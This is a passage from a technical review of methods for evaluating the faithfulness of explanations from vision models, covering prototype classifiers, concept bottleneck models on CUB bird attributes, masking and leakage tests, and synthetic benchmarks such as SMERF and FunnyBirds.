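|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 66.0 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 85.6 |

They also replaced regions with a blurred copy or with noise. Across the three types of replacement, between 62% and 108% of the evidence remained after the part it supposedly came from was removed. The figure can exceed 100% because blurring a part sometimes increases the evidence credited to it.

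Tomczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy losses don't measure the share of a decision that leaked. Part of the loss arises because the networks had never seen isolated fragments. The non-parametric method scored 64.3% when the same area of the bird was divided into five arbitrary chunks, not far above the 56.5% for its own five regions. Small regions also make the task harder. ProtoViT's regions cover only 16% of the image, and giving it larger ones raised its retrained accuracy from 15.4% to 44.8%. PDiscoFormer recovered almost completely with retraining, so its parts contained nearly enough information to identify the birds, although the original model had relied on more information.

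Retained evidence can also be high without any leakage. If a prototype gives a similarity of 0.9 to a perfect match and 0.8 to a blank patch, 89% of the evidence will remain after removal.

A controlled comparison rules out this explanation in one case. Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that processes six parts of the bird separately and also has terms for pairs of parts, which use only the pixels of those two parts. They trained a second version with the same parts, kind of prototypes and way of calculating evidence, but with ordinary attention across the image. After a part was removed, the second version retained 86.0% of that part's evidence, while IsoPartFormer retained 5.9%.

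They then made 1,040 edits, each replacing one part of a bird with the same part from the species that the model ranked next most likely. In the version with ordinary attention, the evidence credited to the new part still favours the original species in 86% of edits, compared with 3% in the isolated version. With ordinary attention, the evidence credited to a swapped wing would therefore mostly reflect the rest of the bird.

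The non-parametric method is a more extreme example. Tomczyk and colleagues retrained it with a larger network and tested 300 images. With all patches present, the tokens on the bird were enough to identify the species with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 9.3% when they encoded the bird region alone, but was 90.0% when they encoded only the region that the model treats as background. Scenery seems unlikely to distinguish 200 species so well, so this "background" may include parts of the bird. Either way, the region highlighted in the explanation didn't contain the evidence, and a keypoint inside that region would not have revealed the problem.

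### Consistency and the effect of removing a part

If keypoints were a good proxy for faithfulness, methods with higher consistency should also describe the effects of their parts more accurately. Tomczyk and colleagues measured both. To measure accuracy, they removed each part on 200 CUB photographs and compared the effect on the output with the contribution given in the explanation. They report the match as a rank correlation, where 1 means the explanation ranked the parts correctly and 0 means its ranking was no better than random.

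| Method | Network | Consistency (%) | Rank correlation with removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | ViT-g | 67.8 | 0.94 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | ViT-B | 63.0 | 0.23 |
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-B | 49.2 | 0.34 |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 30.0 | 0.11 |
| ProtoPFormer | CaiT-XXS | 23.4 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 2.5 | 0.17 |

One can calculate how well the two columns agree by ranking the methods on each. Leaving out IsoPartFormer, the differences between a method's two ranks are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. Spearman's formula for five methods gives:

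1 − (6 × 10) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.5

Adding IsoPartFormer, which comes first on both measures, raises the correlation to 0.71.

Neither correlation is strong evidence. Of the 120 possible orderings of five methods, 27 give a correlation of at least 0.5, so chance alone would produce such a result 22.5% of the time. With six methods, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.71 about 7% of the time. The sixth method is also the researchers' own model, which they designed to do well at removal.

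The positive correlation also disappears among methods that use the same network. Three methods use CaiT-XXS, a small transformer, and two use the larger ViT-B. Within each group, higher consistency goes with a lower rank correlation. The overall trend comes from the larger networks doing better on both measures. These groups are even smaller, and the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 may be noise, so these results don't show that consistency harms faithfulness. But anyone choosing between the two ViT-B methods by consistency score would have picked the one whose explanations were worse at predicting the effects of removal.

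### Changing one property at a time

The ablation of IsoPartFormer is more informative than a comparison of finished methods, which differ in many ways at once. Tomczyk and colleagues started with a basic classifier and added one component at a time.

They measured agreement with the keypoints differently here, by checking whether the model's parts group the keypoints correctly. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing which part contains a keypoint helps identify the keypoint. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the parts correctly group or separate two keypoints, corrected for chance. Both are 100 for a perfect match.

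| Version | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation with removal effects | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic classifier with ordinary attention | 89.9 | 0.53 | 60.0 | 31.5 |
| + isolation of parts | 89.2 | 0.85 | 60.0 | 31.5 |
| + division of parts into sub-parts | 89.2 | 0.85 | 68.6 | 51.0 |
| + terms for pairs of parts | 90.0 | 0.85 | 68.6 | 51.0 |
| + further training in isolation | 91.9 | 0.90 | 68.6 | 51.0 |

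Isolation raised the rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 but didn't change the agreement with keypoints, because the parts stayed in the same place. The proxy therefore can't distinguish the two versions, and neither can any other score that depends only on the location of the parts.

The gap is larger after full training. When the researchers removed pixels, the rank correlation was 0.31 for the version with ordinary attention and 0.90 for the isolated version, even though both versions had identical parts. The ordinary version was slightly more accurate (92.6% against 91.9%), so a researcher who compared the two on accuracy and keypoint agreement would choose the less faithful one.

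The pattern seems to be reversed in the third row, with much better keypoint agreement and no change in faithfulness, but the agreement improved for 16 sub-parts that the classifier doesn't use for its decision. The classifier uses the six larger parts, whose agreement with the keypoints fell slightly, from 60.0 to 56.8 on NMI and from 31.5 to 29.2 on ARI. The experiment therefore can't show whether better parts would have made the explanations more faithful.

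Some of IsoPartFormer's success also follows from its design. The model adds up separate terms for parts and pairs, so removing a part mostly removes the terms shown in the explanation. The figure of 0.94 comes from removing a part's tokens, which matches the way the model is built, and removing pixels gives 0.90. Both tests keep the original division of the bird into parts, which the model computes from the whole photograph. When Tomczyk and colleagues recomputed the parts after each removal, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62, and from 0.37 to 0.06 for the version with ordinary attention.

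The evidence is otherwise fairly narrow. The faithfulness tests used 200 images per dataset, and the researchers were evaluating their own model. Isolation also gave the higher correlation when they compared the two versions on aircraft, cars and a set of everyday objects. They ran ProtoPNet on a transformer instead of one of its usual convolutional networks, so their figures don't show how much the original leaks.

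Avoiding leakage doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Sum-of-Parts, an older method that encodes groups of patches separately, had very little leakage, but the rank correlation of its explanations was only 0.04. Its groups overlapped almost completely, so they couldn't show which region mattered.

### When a keypoint check is useful

An explanation that compares heads is correct only if the regions are heads and the similarity between them affected the decision. Keypoints test only the first condition. Consistency is therefore a reasonable requirement for a prototype presented as a named part, provided that the box suits the size of the part. Faithfulness in general does not require consistency, since a model may use a colour that appears on several parts.

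IsoPartFormer also shows why a faithful model may need such a check. Tomczyk and colleagues could divide the bird into as few as two parts without introducing leakage or losing accuracy. With two parts the model identified 92.3% of birds, slightly more than with six, but the NMI was only 31.8. With eight parts the NMI rose to 68.9 and accuracy fell to 91.4%. The two-part explanation attributes the decision to something like the front and the back of the bird, which may be accurate, but a reader learns little from it about how the species differ.

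Testing whether the model used a part requires intervening on that part. Researchers can do this on real photographs by isolating parts or swapping them. The FunnyBirds dataset makes removal cleaner because its synthetic birds have removable parts.

### What people can do with prototypes

Keypoints are also a substitute for asking people whether they understand a prototype. Nauta and Seifert review several studies that asked people directly. In one, 15 participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes totally useful for identifying the class, and only 20% of those in ProtoTree, a tree-shaped variant.

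HIVE, a framework for human studies that Sunnie Kim and colleagues published in 2022, measures participants' performance rather than their opinions. In one task, participants predict the model's output from its explanations. According to Nauta and Seifert, when the model was right, participants succeeded in 43% of cases with ProtoTree and 48% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. When it was wrong, they succeeded in 33% with ProtoTree and 36% with Grad-CAM. Prototypes gave no advantage over heatmaps in either case. Kim and colleagues also warned that people tend to believe a prediction is correct simply because an explanation accompanies it.

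Tomczyk and colleagues adapted these tasks for a pilot study with 33 participants. In one task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought belonged to the true species. The researchers also counted how often the choice matched the model's prediction. In another task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the hidden prediction was correct. Random guessing would give 25% in the first task and 50% in the second.

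| Method | Chose the true species | Chose the model's prediction | Judged correctness (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |

IsoPartFormer's lead in choosing the true species was statistically significant only against PDiscoFormer, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Grad-CAM was best at helping people recognise wrong predictions. With PDiscoFormer, participants judged 77% of predictions to be correct and rejected only 24% of the wrong ones.

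Participants did worse with PDiscoFormer than with ProtoViT on all three measures, even though PDiscoFormer had a higher keypoint consistency (49.2% against 30.0%) and a higher rank correlation with removal effects (0.34 against 0.11). The format of the explanations may account for some of this difference. PDiscoFormer's explanations combined a map of parts with a heatmap, while ProtoViT's showed matching pieces of two photographs side by side.

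## Attribute labels as a test of concept and part representations

A keypoint marks where a bird's bill is, but not its colour or shape. CUB has separate attribute labels for these, such as "has a black bill". Some classifiers predict the attributes first and then use them to predict the species, so that a person can read the attributes as reasons for the prediction. Researchers often judge these classifiers by how accurately they predict the attributes.

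### Predicting attributes before the class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described a general design for such classifiers. One network turns the image into concept scores, one for each named attribute, and another predicts the class from those scores alone:

concept scores = g(image)

predicted class = f(concept scores)

Because f takes only the scores as input, a user can change a score and see how f's output changes. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray can set "bone spur" to absent, and f then recalculates the severity of the arthritis.

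Koh and colleagues trained the two networks either separately or jointly. Joint training minimises a combined loss, in which λ sets the importance of the attributes:

joint loss = error in the class + λ × total error in the attributes

Their joint model identified 80.1% of the birds in CUB, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary classifier, and predicted 96.9% of the attribute labels correctly. They interpreted high concept accuracy as a sign that the model's concepts match the true ones, so that a user's corrections should work. In a footnote, they warned that a model could also score well by learning spurious correlations if the validation images contained them. The CUB labels they used create such a correlation.

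### One set of labels for each species

A single crowdworker originally labelled each CUB photograph for 312 attributes. The workers weren't bird experts, and some called a belly red where others called it rufous (reddish-brown). Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species. They acknowledged that the shared labels are wrong for some photographs, because a part may be hidden and because males, females and young birds can look different.

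Suppose a species has ten test photographs. All ten show its black bill, six show its orange legs, and four show the red crown that only males have. One model outputs exactly the attributes visible in each photograph. Another identifies the species and outputs the attributes associated with it.

| Attribute | Photographs showing it | Species label | Correct, reporting what is visible | Correct, looking up the species |
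|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black bill | 10 | present | 10 | 10 |
| Orange legs | 6 | present | 6 | 10 |
| Red crown | 4 | absent | 6 | 10 |
| Concept accuracy | | | 22 of 30 (73%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

If the evaluator scored both models against what the photographs show, the two results would swap.

The lookup model would have high concept accuracy even if it sometimes mistook the species. Suppose it identifies 80% of birds correctly and confuses the others with species that share 85% of their attribute labels. Its concept accuracy is then 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.97, about the same as the joint model's. The joint model's concept accuracy therefore can't show whether it worked by lookup.

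Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels with the original per-photograph labels. The two agreed for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. A bottleneck model trained on species labels matched 94.6% of the species labels but only 81.1% of the per-photograph labels.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score well above 82% on species labels only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible. This seems too strict, because some of the disagreement comes from crowdworkers' mistakes. When a worker wrongly calls a red belly rufous, a model that sees the colour correctly will agree with the species label. Keeping only the labels that workers were certain about raised the agreement to just 84%, but workers may have been certain about some wrong labels too.

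Hidden parts also explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. In about 65% of the conflicts, the worker marked an attribute as present when it was absent according to the species label, as with the red crown in the example.

### Concept scores that contain extra information

If a model predicts the class from the named attributes alone, it shouldn't do much better than a predictor given only their true values. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. They trained each model with only one of ten clinical concepts, such as joint space narrowing, and compared it with predicting the grade from that concept's true value.

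Depending on the concept, predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave a root-mean-square error of 0.59 to 0.80, while using the jointly trained model's score gave only 0.44 to 0.50. The model's single score must therefore have contained information about the grade beyond the concept. It could do so because the score can take any value, and joint training rewards any value that helps to predict the grade. Training the two networks separately gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those with the true values. Radiologists had labelled these concepts for each X-ray, so extra information can enter the scores even without class-level labels.

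Saralajew and colleagues made a similar comparison on CUB. A classifier given the true per-photograph attributes identified only 37.5% of the birds. A jointly trained bottleneck model that learned from the same kind of labels identified 58.2%, and a simple classifier using only its concept scores identified 57.2%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the labels are noisy and record only presence or absence, while a model can also detect degrees of a colour or shape.

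To find out where the extra information came from, they limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. With species labels for training, the concept scores of a ResNet50 were enough to identify 72% of the birds. This fell to 43% when each score depended on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, 32% with 17-pixel patches, and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Much of the species information in the scores therefore came from a wider view of the bird. But small patches also make legitimate evidence harder to detect, since a wing pattern may not fit inside one. Concept accuracy fell from 95.8% with the full view to 90.4% with 33-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel patches.

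### Masking the named part

A model can score a concept correctly using the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps for individual concepts on CUB and found that the maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, while those for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models could predict the length of a bill without seeing the bill. These results depend on saliency maps, which may be unfaithful, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods were poorly suited to concepts.

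Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the models directly by masking parts of the image. For each concept they measured:

relevant masking = change in the concept's score when its own part is masked

irrelevant masking = change in the concept's score when an unrelated part is masked

If the score depends on the right part, the first number should be much larger. The experiments used bottleneck models on CUB, on COCO photographs with concepts such as "contains a bowl", and on synthetic images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. The scores run from 0 to 1.

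| Images | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |

Raman and colleagues found that, on CUB, masking the part named in an attribute had almost the same effect as masking a different part. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after they covered the tail. They think the models predict tail colour from the head or body.

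They also searched for the most damaging change outside the relevant region:

locality leakage = largest possible change in a concept's score when only pixels outside its region change

For the synthetic-shapes model in the table, this was 1.0, the maximum, although masking the other shapes had changed its scores by only 0.052. The search shows that outside pixels can control the score, but it uses specially constructed patterns that ordinary images may never contain. Masking gives a better idea of what the model normally uses.

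The two tests can also rank models differently. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, reduced leakage on synthetic shapes to 0.72. But they did worse on the masking test, where relevant and irrelevant masking had nearly the same effect (0.380 and 0.355). Raman and colleagues still recommend these models, partly because of the lower leakage.

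Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model on CUB by blurring the part that each concept describes. The concept's score fell by an average of 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random blur. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who inspected the concept scores would often see no reason for the change.

To isolate the effect of the labels, they trained the same 33-pixel model once on species labels and once on per-photograph labels. Each score came from one patch, so they could check whether that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right keypoint in an image 224 pixels wide.

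| Part described by the concept | Near the keypoint, species labels | Near the keypoint, per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on species labels, the model mostly used the head to predict attributes of other parts. The head is very useful for identifying the species, and the species determines all the labels. Per-photograph labels reduced this problem, although the model still rarely located tails and legs. The majority vote therefore affects both what a model learns and how evaluators score it.

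### Evidence that spreads between parts

Many concept and part-based models start from a pretrained vision transformer and average its patch features over a region such as the wing. Isolation audits of finished classifiers showed that these features can contain information from outside that region. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues used attribute labels to measure this leakage in the pretrained networks themselves in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026).

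They divided each image into parts with PDiscoFormer and trained a simple linear classifier on the features of each part to predict the attributes of every part. For example, they used wing features to predict both wing colour and bill colour. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it, with 1 as a perfect score. For the attributes of part g, they defined:

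part specificity(g) = average mAP using features from g − average mAP using features from the other parts

The final score is the average over all parts. A value near zero means that features from the wrong part predict an attribute almost as well as features from the right one.

A low value doesn't prove leakage, because the parts of a bird really are related. If birds with black wings usually have black heads, a photograph cropped to the wing gives real information about the head. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared two ways of extracting the features:

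- Late masking passes the whole image through the network and then averages the features inside the part. By then, the wing features may contain information from the head.
- Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, so the features of the wing can depend only on the wing's own patches.

For example, suppose that with late masking, head features predict head colour with an mAP of 0.40 and wing features with 0.38, for a specificity of 0.02. With early masking, the figures might be 0.39 and 0.32, for a specificity of 0.07. The isolated wing still reaches 0.32 because head and wing colours are correlated. The extra 0.06 with late masking is a sign of leakage.

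The table gives the specificity on CUB and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels such as "big nose" and "wearing hat". The networks differ mainly in how they were trained. Early masking was not straightforward to apply to SelfPatch and SAM because they lack the summary token it uses.

| Network | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
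| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

With late masking, the right part had an advantage of less than 0.1 in every case. Across the seven networks that allow both methods, early masking on average roughly doubled specificity on CUB and raised it sevenfold on CelebA. The comparison included CLIPpy, DenseSSL, SelfPatch and SAM because their training should encourage more local features, but none came close to the early-masking results on CelebA.

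The comparison between the datasets shows why early masking is necessary. With late masking alone, specificity is about equally low for birds and faces. With early masking, it rises to about 0.26 for faces but stays below 0.08 for birds. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that the colours of a bird's parts are strongly correlated, whereas wearing a hat is only weakly correlated with smiling. If so, much of the low specificity on CUB reflects real correlation between parts.

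The difference between early and late masking isn't a perfect measure of leakage either. The pretrained networks had mostly learned from whole images, so they may extract unusually poor features from isolated parts. The outline of a part can also reveal something about the rest of the object. And early masking can't correct for attribute labels that are the same for every bird of a species, because a model that recognises the species from an isolated head can predict the label for leg colour without any leakage.

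### Findings that can appear in different places

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to a fixed part. A fracture, for example, can occur in any bone, so for chest X-rays Aniraj and colleagues used the radiologists' outlines from CheXlocalize. For each finding, they identified the part whose features gave the highest score for it and calculated:

most predictive part overlap = X-rays where that part overlaps the outline / all X-rays with the finding

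Early masking raised the average over ten findings from 0.49 to 0.57 for DINOv3, from 0.52 to 0.56 for DINOv2, and from 0.53 to 0.62 for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The largest change was for pneumothorax with RAD-DINO, from 0.40 to 0.90, but all the pneumothorax figures are multiples of 0.1, so they may come from only about ten X-rays. RAD-DINO got worse on lung lesions, falling from 0.43 to 0.36.

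Even a single pixel of overlap counts, so larger parts have an advantage. This affects comparisons in which the parts change, but not the comparison between early and late masking, where the parts are the same.

### Models designed to keep evidence local

Aniraj and colleagues also built a two-stage model that finds the parts and then processes each one separately. Their preferred version predicts from strictly separated parts and, during training, uses softer boundaries to work out how the parts should change. Specificity was 0.056 on CUB and 0.167 on CelebA, compared with 0.035 and 0.017 for a one-stage model.

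On chest X-rays, the overlap for the most predictive part rose from 0.58 to 0.76. Some of this gain probably came from larger parts, since the one-stage model often marked only the left lung and the new one covered both. A version that separated the parts just as strictly but didn't expand them scored only 0.56.

Strict separation made predictions less accurate on all three datasets. mAP fell from 72.0% to 63.5% on CelebA but only from 34.7% to 34.2% on CUB. On chest X-rays, the area under the ROC curve fell from 87.6% to 81.0%. Adding the whole-image predictions from the first stage raised all three figures above those of the one-stage model. But the combined prediction again uses features that can leak, so it no longer guarantees that the evidence came from the named part. The two-stage model also takes about twice as long to process an image.

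*SL-CBM* uses a different remedy, a model that produces a map for each concept and calculates the concept scores from these maps and a summary of the whole image. On RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with outlines for 18 attributes, the model predicted concepts more accurately than an earlier method, CSS (90.2% versus 85.7%). But its concept maps overlapped the outlines slightly less, with an intersection over union of 16.2% versus 17.1%. It did better on a modified score that ignores parts of the outline the map misses (44.6% versus 39.3%).

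These comparisons are hard to interpret because the CSS maps came from Grad-CAM, so the results depend on the saliency method as well as the model. The overlap scores are also weighted by classification accuracy. On CUB, correcting concepts by hand reduced SL-CBM's errors but made CSS and another earlier model worse, which is more direct evidence that SL-CBM's concepts are useful. However, SL-CBM's maps use features from a pretrained transformer, and its scores also use a summary of the whole image, so a well-placed map doesn't guarantee that the evidence came from the highlighted area.

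### When species labels are sufficient

Majority voting reduces labeling errors when crowdworkers make independent mistakes. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time, and CUB has an average of 59 photographs per species to vote across. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends the vote on the grounds that the original labels are too noisy and voting improves overall performance. In experiments by Saralajew and colleagues, the standard bottleneck model identified 72.6% of birds after training on species-level attribute labels and 58.2% after training on per-photograph labels. Some of that gain may come from cleaner labels and some from making the species easier to encode in the concept scores.

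Attributes shared across species can also discourage some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues placed each species on its own type of background during training and changed the backgrounds for the test. The joint bottleneck model misidentified 48.2% of the birds, compared with 62.7% for an ordinary classifier. The background is a poor clue to an attribute such as black wings because several species on different backgrounds share it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model used the wings or another part of the bird.

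A controlled experiment by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suggests that concept labels need to vary independently of one another if a model is to link each concept to the right part of the image. They generated images of three playing cards and trained a model to classify the poker hand, using the individual cards as concepts. When the cards varied freely, saliency maps for most concepts placed 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. In another version, each of six hands always contained the same three cards, just as each bird species always has the same attributes. Most of the maps then no longer highlighted the right card, although concept accuracy was slightly higher (99.99% compared with 99.93%).

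All the labels in this experiment were correct and all the cards were visible, so label noise and hidden parts can't explain the difference. The two and four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush, and always together, so a model could use either card to predict both. The four of clubs and four of spades each appeared in two hands, with different cards alongside them each time, and the maps located them correctly. The three of hearts also appeared with different cards in its two hands but wasn't among the well-located cards, so some variation in the surrounding cards isn't always enough for the maps to locate a card well.

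Raman and colleagues give a formula for how well a model can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose that s other concepts can each serve as a clue. Each clue is present with probability at least β, and the prediction from it is wrong with probability at most α. Then some predictor that uses only these clues has:

error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The last term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With five clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the error is at most about 8%. A model could then reach 92% concept accuracy without using the named part.

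Species-level attribute labels are adequate for training or testing a visual concept when the attribute is visible in nearly every photograph of the species and its combinations with other attributes vary enough to distinguish it from them. CUB often fails the first condition, and its 112 attributes occur in at most 200 combinations, one for each species. Even when both conditions hold, showing that the model uses the right part requires a masking test.

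For some purposes, the species label is the right one to use. Someone compiling a field guide wants to know whether a species has orange legs, even if grass hides them in one photograph. But a user who corrects a model's concepts needs to know what the photograph shows. Koh and colleagues partly allowed for this in their correction experiments by setting an attribute to absent when its part wasn't visible. They still used the species label for visible parts, so a male's red crown would count as absent if most photographs of the species showed females.

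## Synthetic images with a known right answer

Features in photographs come in combinations that nobody chose, but a researcher who generates the images can decide which features appear together and which of them determine the label. If a model can succeed only by using certain features, the researcher knows what a faithful explanation should highlight. This is ground truth by construction, and it takes three steps:

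1. Build images in which only the chosen features predict the label.
2. Train a model and check that it relies on those features.
3. Compute explanations and compare them with the location of the features.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 69 works that scored explanations against human annotations and 50 that used synthetic data. It treats agreement with human annotations as evidence of plausibility. Synthetic data can give evidence of faithfulness, provided the data encode exactly one rationale. Grids of photographs have a weaker basis. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) describes it as an assumption that evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs with that label.

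### Letters and boxes

Kim and colleagues built SMERF, a simplified version of the baseball bat example they had used to criticise the pointing game. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects in random positions on a black background. The objects are a letter (A or B), a big box 10 pixels wide and a small box 4 pixels wide. The letter stands for the bat, and the boxes for the glove and the hitter.

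The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which Kim and colleagues call buckets. A rule then gives each bucket a label of 0 or 1. They used seven rules:

| Regions that matter | The label is 1 when |
|---|---|
| One | the big box is present |
| One | the letter is B |
| Several | both boxes are present |
| Several | there is a small box and also a big box, or there is no small box and the letter is B |
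| Several | there is a big box and also a small box, or there is no big box and the letter is B |
| Several | there is a small box and the letter is B, or there is no small box but a big box |
| Several | there is a big box and the letter is B, or there is no big box but a small box |

For each rule, they trained a convolutional network and tested it on new images from every bucket. Some buckets differ by only one object, so the results show which objects affect the answer. Under the rule that requires both boxes, for example, the network should give the same answer whether the letter is A, B or absent. Accuracy was 100% in every bucket for the two one-region rules and at least 96.8% for the both-boxes rule. For the last four rules, accuracy in the worst bucket was 90%, so the intended rules describe those networks well but not perfectly.

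Once Kim and colleagues had verified a rule, they could list the objects that a map should highlight in each bucket. Some of these lists are debatable. Under the fifth rule, an image with a big box, a letter and no small box has the label 0, and they count only the big box as correct. But the label also depends on the absence of the small box, and a map can't highlight an object that isn't in the image.

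They scored the maps in two ways. For intersection over union, they kept as many of the highest-valued pixels as the correct object contains and required an overlap of 0.5. This score can miss errors, as in their example of a map that gives a value of 1 to the pixels of the correct object and 0.8 to those of an irrelevant one. The overlap is perfect because only the correct object's pixels are kept. They therefore also measured the share of saliency on each object, as in the energy-based pointing game. In the example, this share is 0.75 for the correct object and 0.24 for the irrelevant one.

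### One region and several regions

Kim and colleagues tested ten saliency methods. Most did reasonably well on average when one region determined the label, but none reached an average overlap of 0.5 when several regions interacted. On the share of saliency, three methods narrowly passed 0.5 with interacting regions: Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one), layer-wise relevance propagation, and DeepLIFT (which compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference image). Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP had passed 0.5 with one region, but their scores fell further when regions interacted.

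Many failures don't show up in the averages. Only one version of DeepLIFT put more than half of its saliency on the right object in every relevant bucket for both one-region rules. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation did so for the both-boxes rule. No method did so for any of the last four rules.

Under the fifth rule, most methods did well on images with a small box but no big box, where the letter determines the label. All of them failed when the big box was present and the letter was irrelevant. For images with a big box and the letter B, most maps gave more saliency to the letter. A method that always favoured the letter, whatever rule the network followed, would produce the same successes and failures, so it could seem to succeed on the first group of images without being faithful.

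Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the comparison, highlighted almost every object under every rule. Its maps alone couldn't show whether a network used the letter, a box or both.

The design may also favour some methods. Integrated Gradients and several others multiply by the pixel's value or by its difference from a black image, so black pixels get no credit. Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation don't include this multiplication, and all four did badly even on the one-region rules. Grad-CAM struggles with the small box, as it did with small tumours. For the rules with several regions, Kim and colleagues used a deeper network whose last convolutional layer has a grid of about 4 by 4, so each cell is about 16 pixels wide, while the small box is only 4 pixels wide. The extra layer can't explain the whole drop in performance, because performance also fell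 with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard classifiers.

Finally, they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst bucket, every method's share of saliency was far below 0.5, even when one region determined the label. As on the black background, the share was lower still when regions interacted. Part of the overall fall comes from how the share is measured. The big box covers only 2.4% of the image and the small one 0.4%, so a little noise across the whole stadium greatly lowers the share on the object. A low share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the method confused one object with another.

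### Birds with removable parts

Boxes and letters are simple enough to control but look nothing like the photographs that people want explained. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species combines one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, and the researchers can remove any of these parts from a bird. The parts allow 2,592 combinations, from which the researchers chose the 50 species.

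Removal tests often show a network images unlike those it was trained on. To avoid this, Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training set, so a network tested on a bird without a beak has seen similar birds before. For these training images, they counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct.

They score an explanation on six tests, all from 0 to 1:

| Test | A good explanation |
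|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | marks a set of parts sufficient to identify the species |
| Preservation check | marks parts that are enough to keep the network's answer the same |
| Deletion check | marks parts whose removal changes the answer |
| Distractibility | leaves out parts and objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5% |
| Single deletion | ranks the parts by how much removing each one lowers the class score |
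| Target sensitivity | credits different parts when explaining different species |

The first four tests make up the score for completeness. The single deletion test measures what Hesse and colleagues call correctness, which is close to faithfulness:

single deletion = 1/2 + 1/2 × average rank correlation between the importance of the parts and the effects of removing them

A random ranking therefore scores about 0.5. Unlike the rules in SMERF, this standard comes from experiments on the trained network, so it doesn't depend on the network following an intended rule. But the test removes only one part at a time. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to recognise a species, removing one may change little, making both seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately.

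They evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and found that all of them were weak on correctness. The ranking of the methods also changed with the network.

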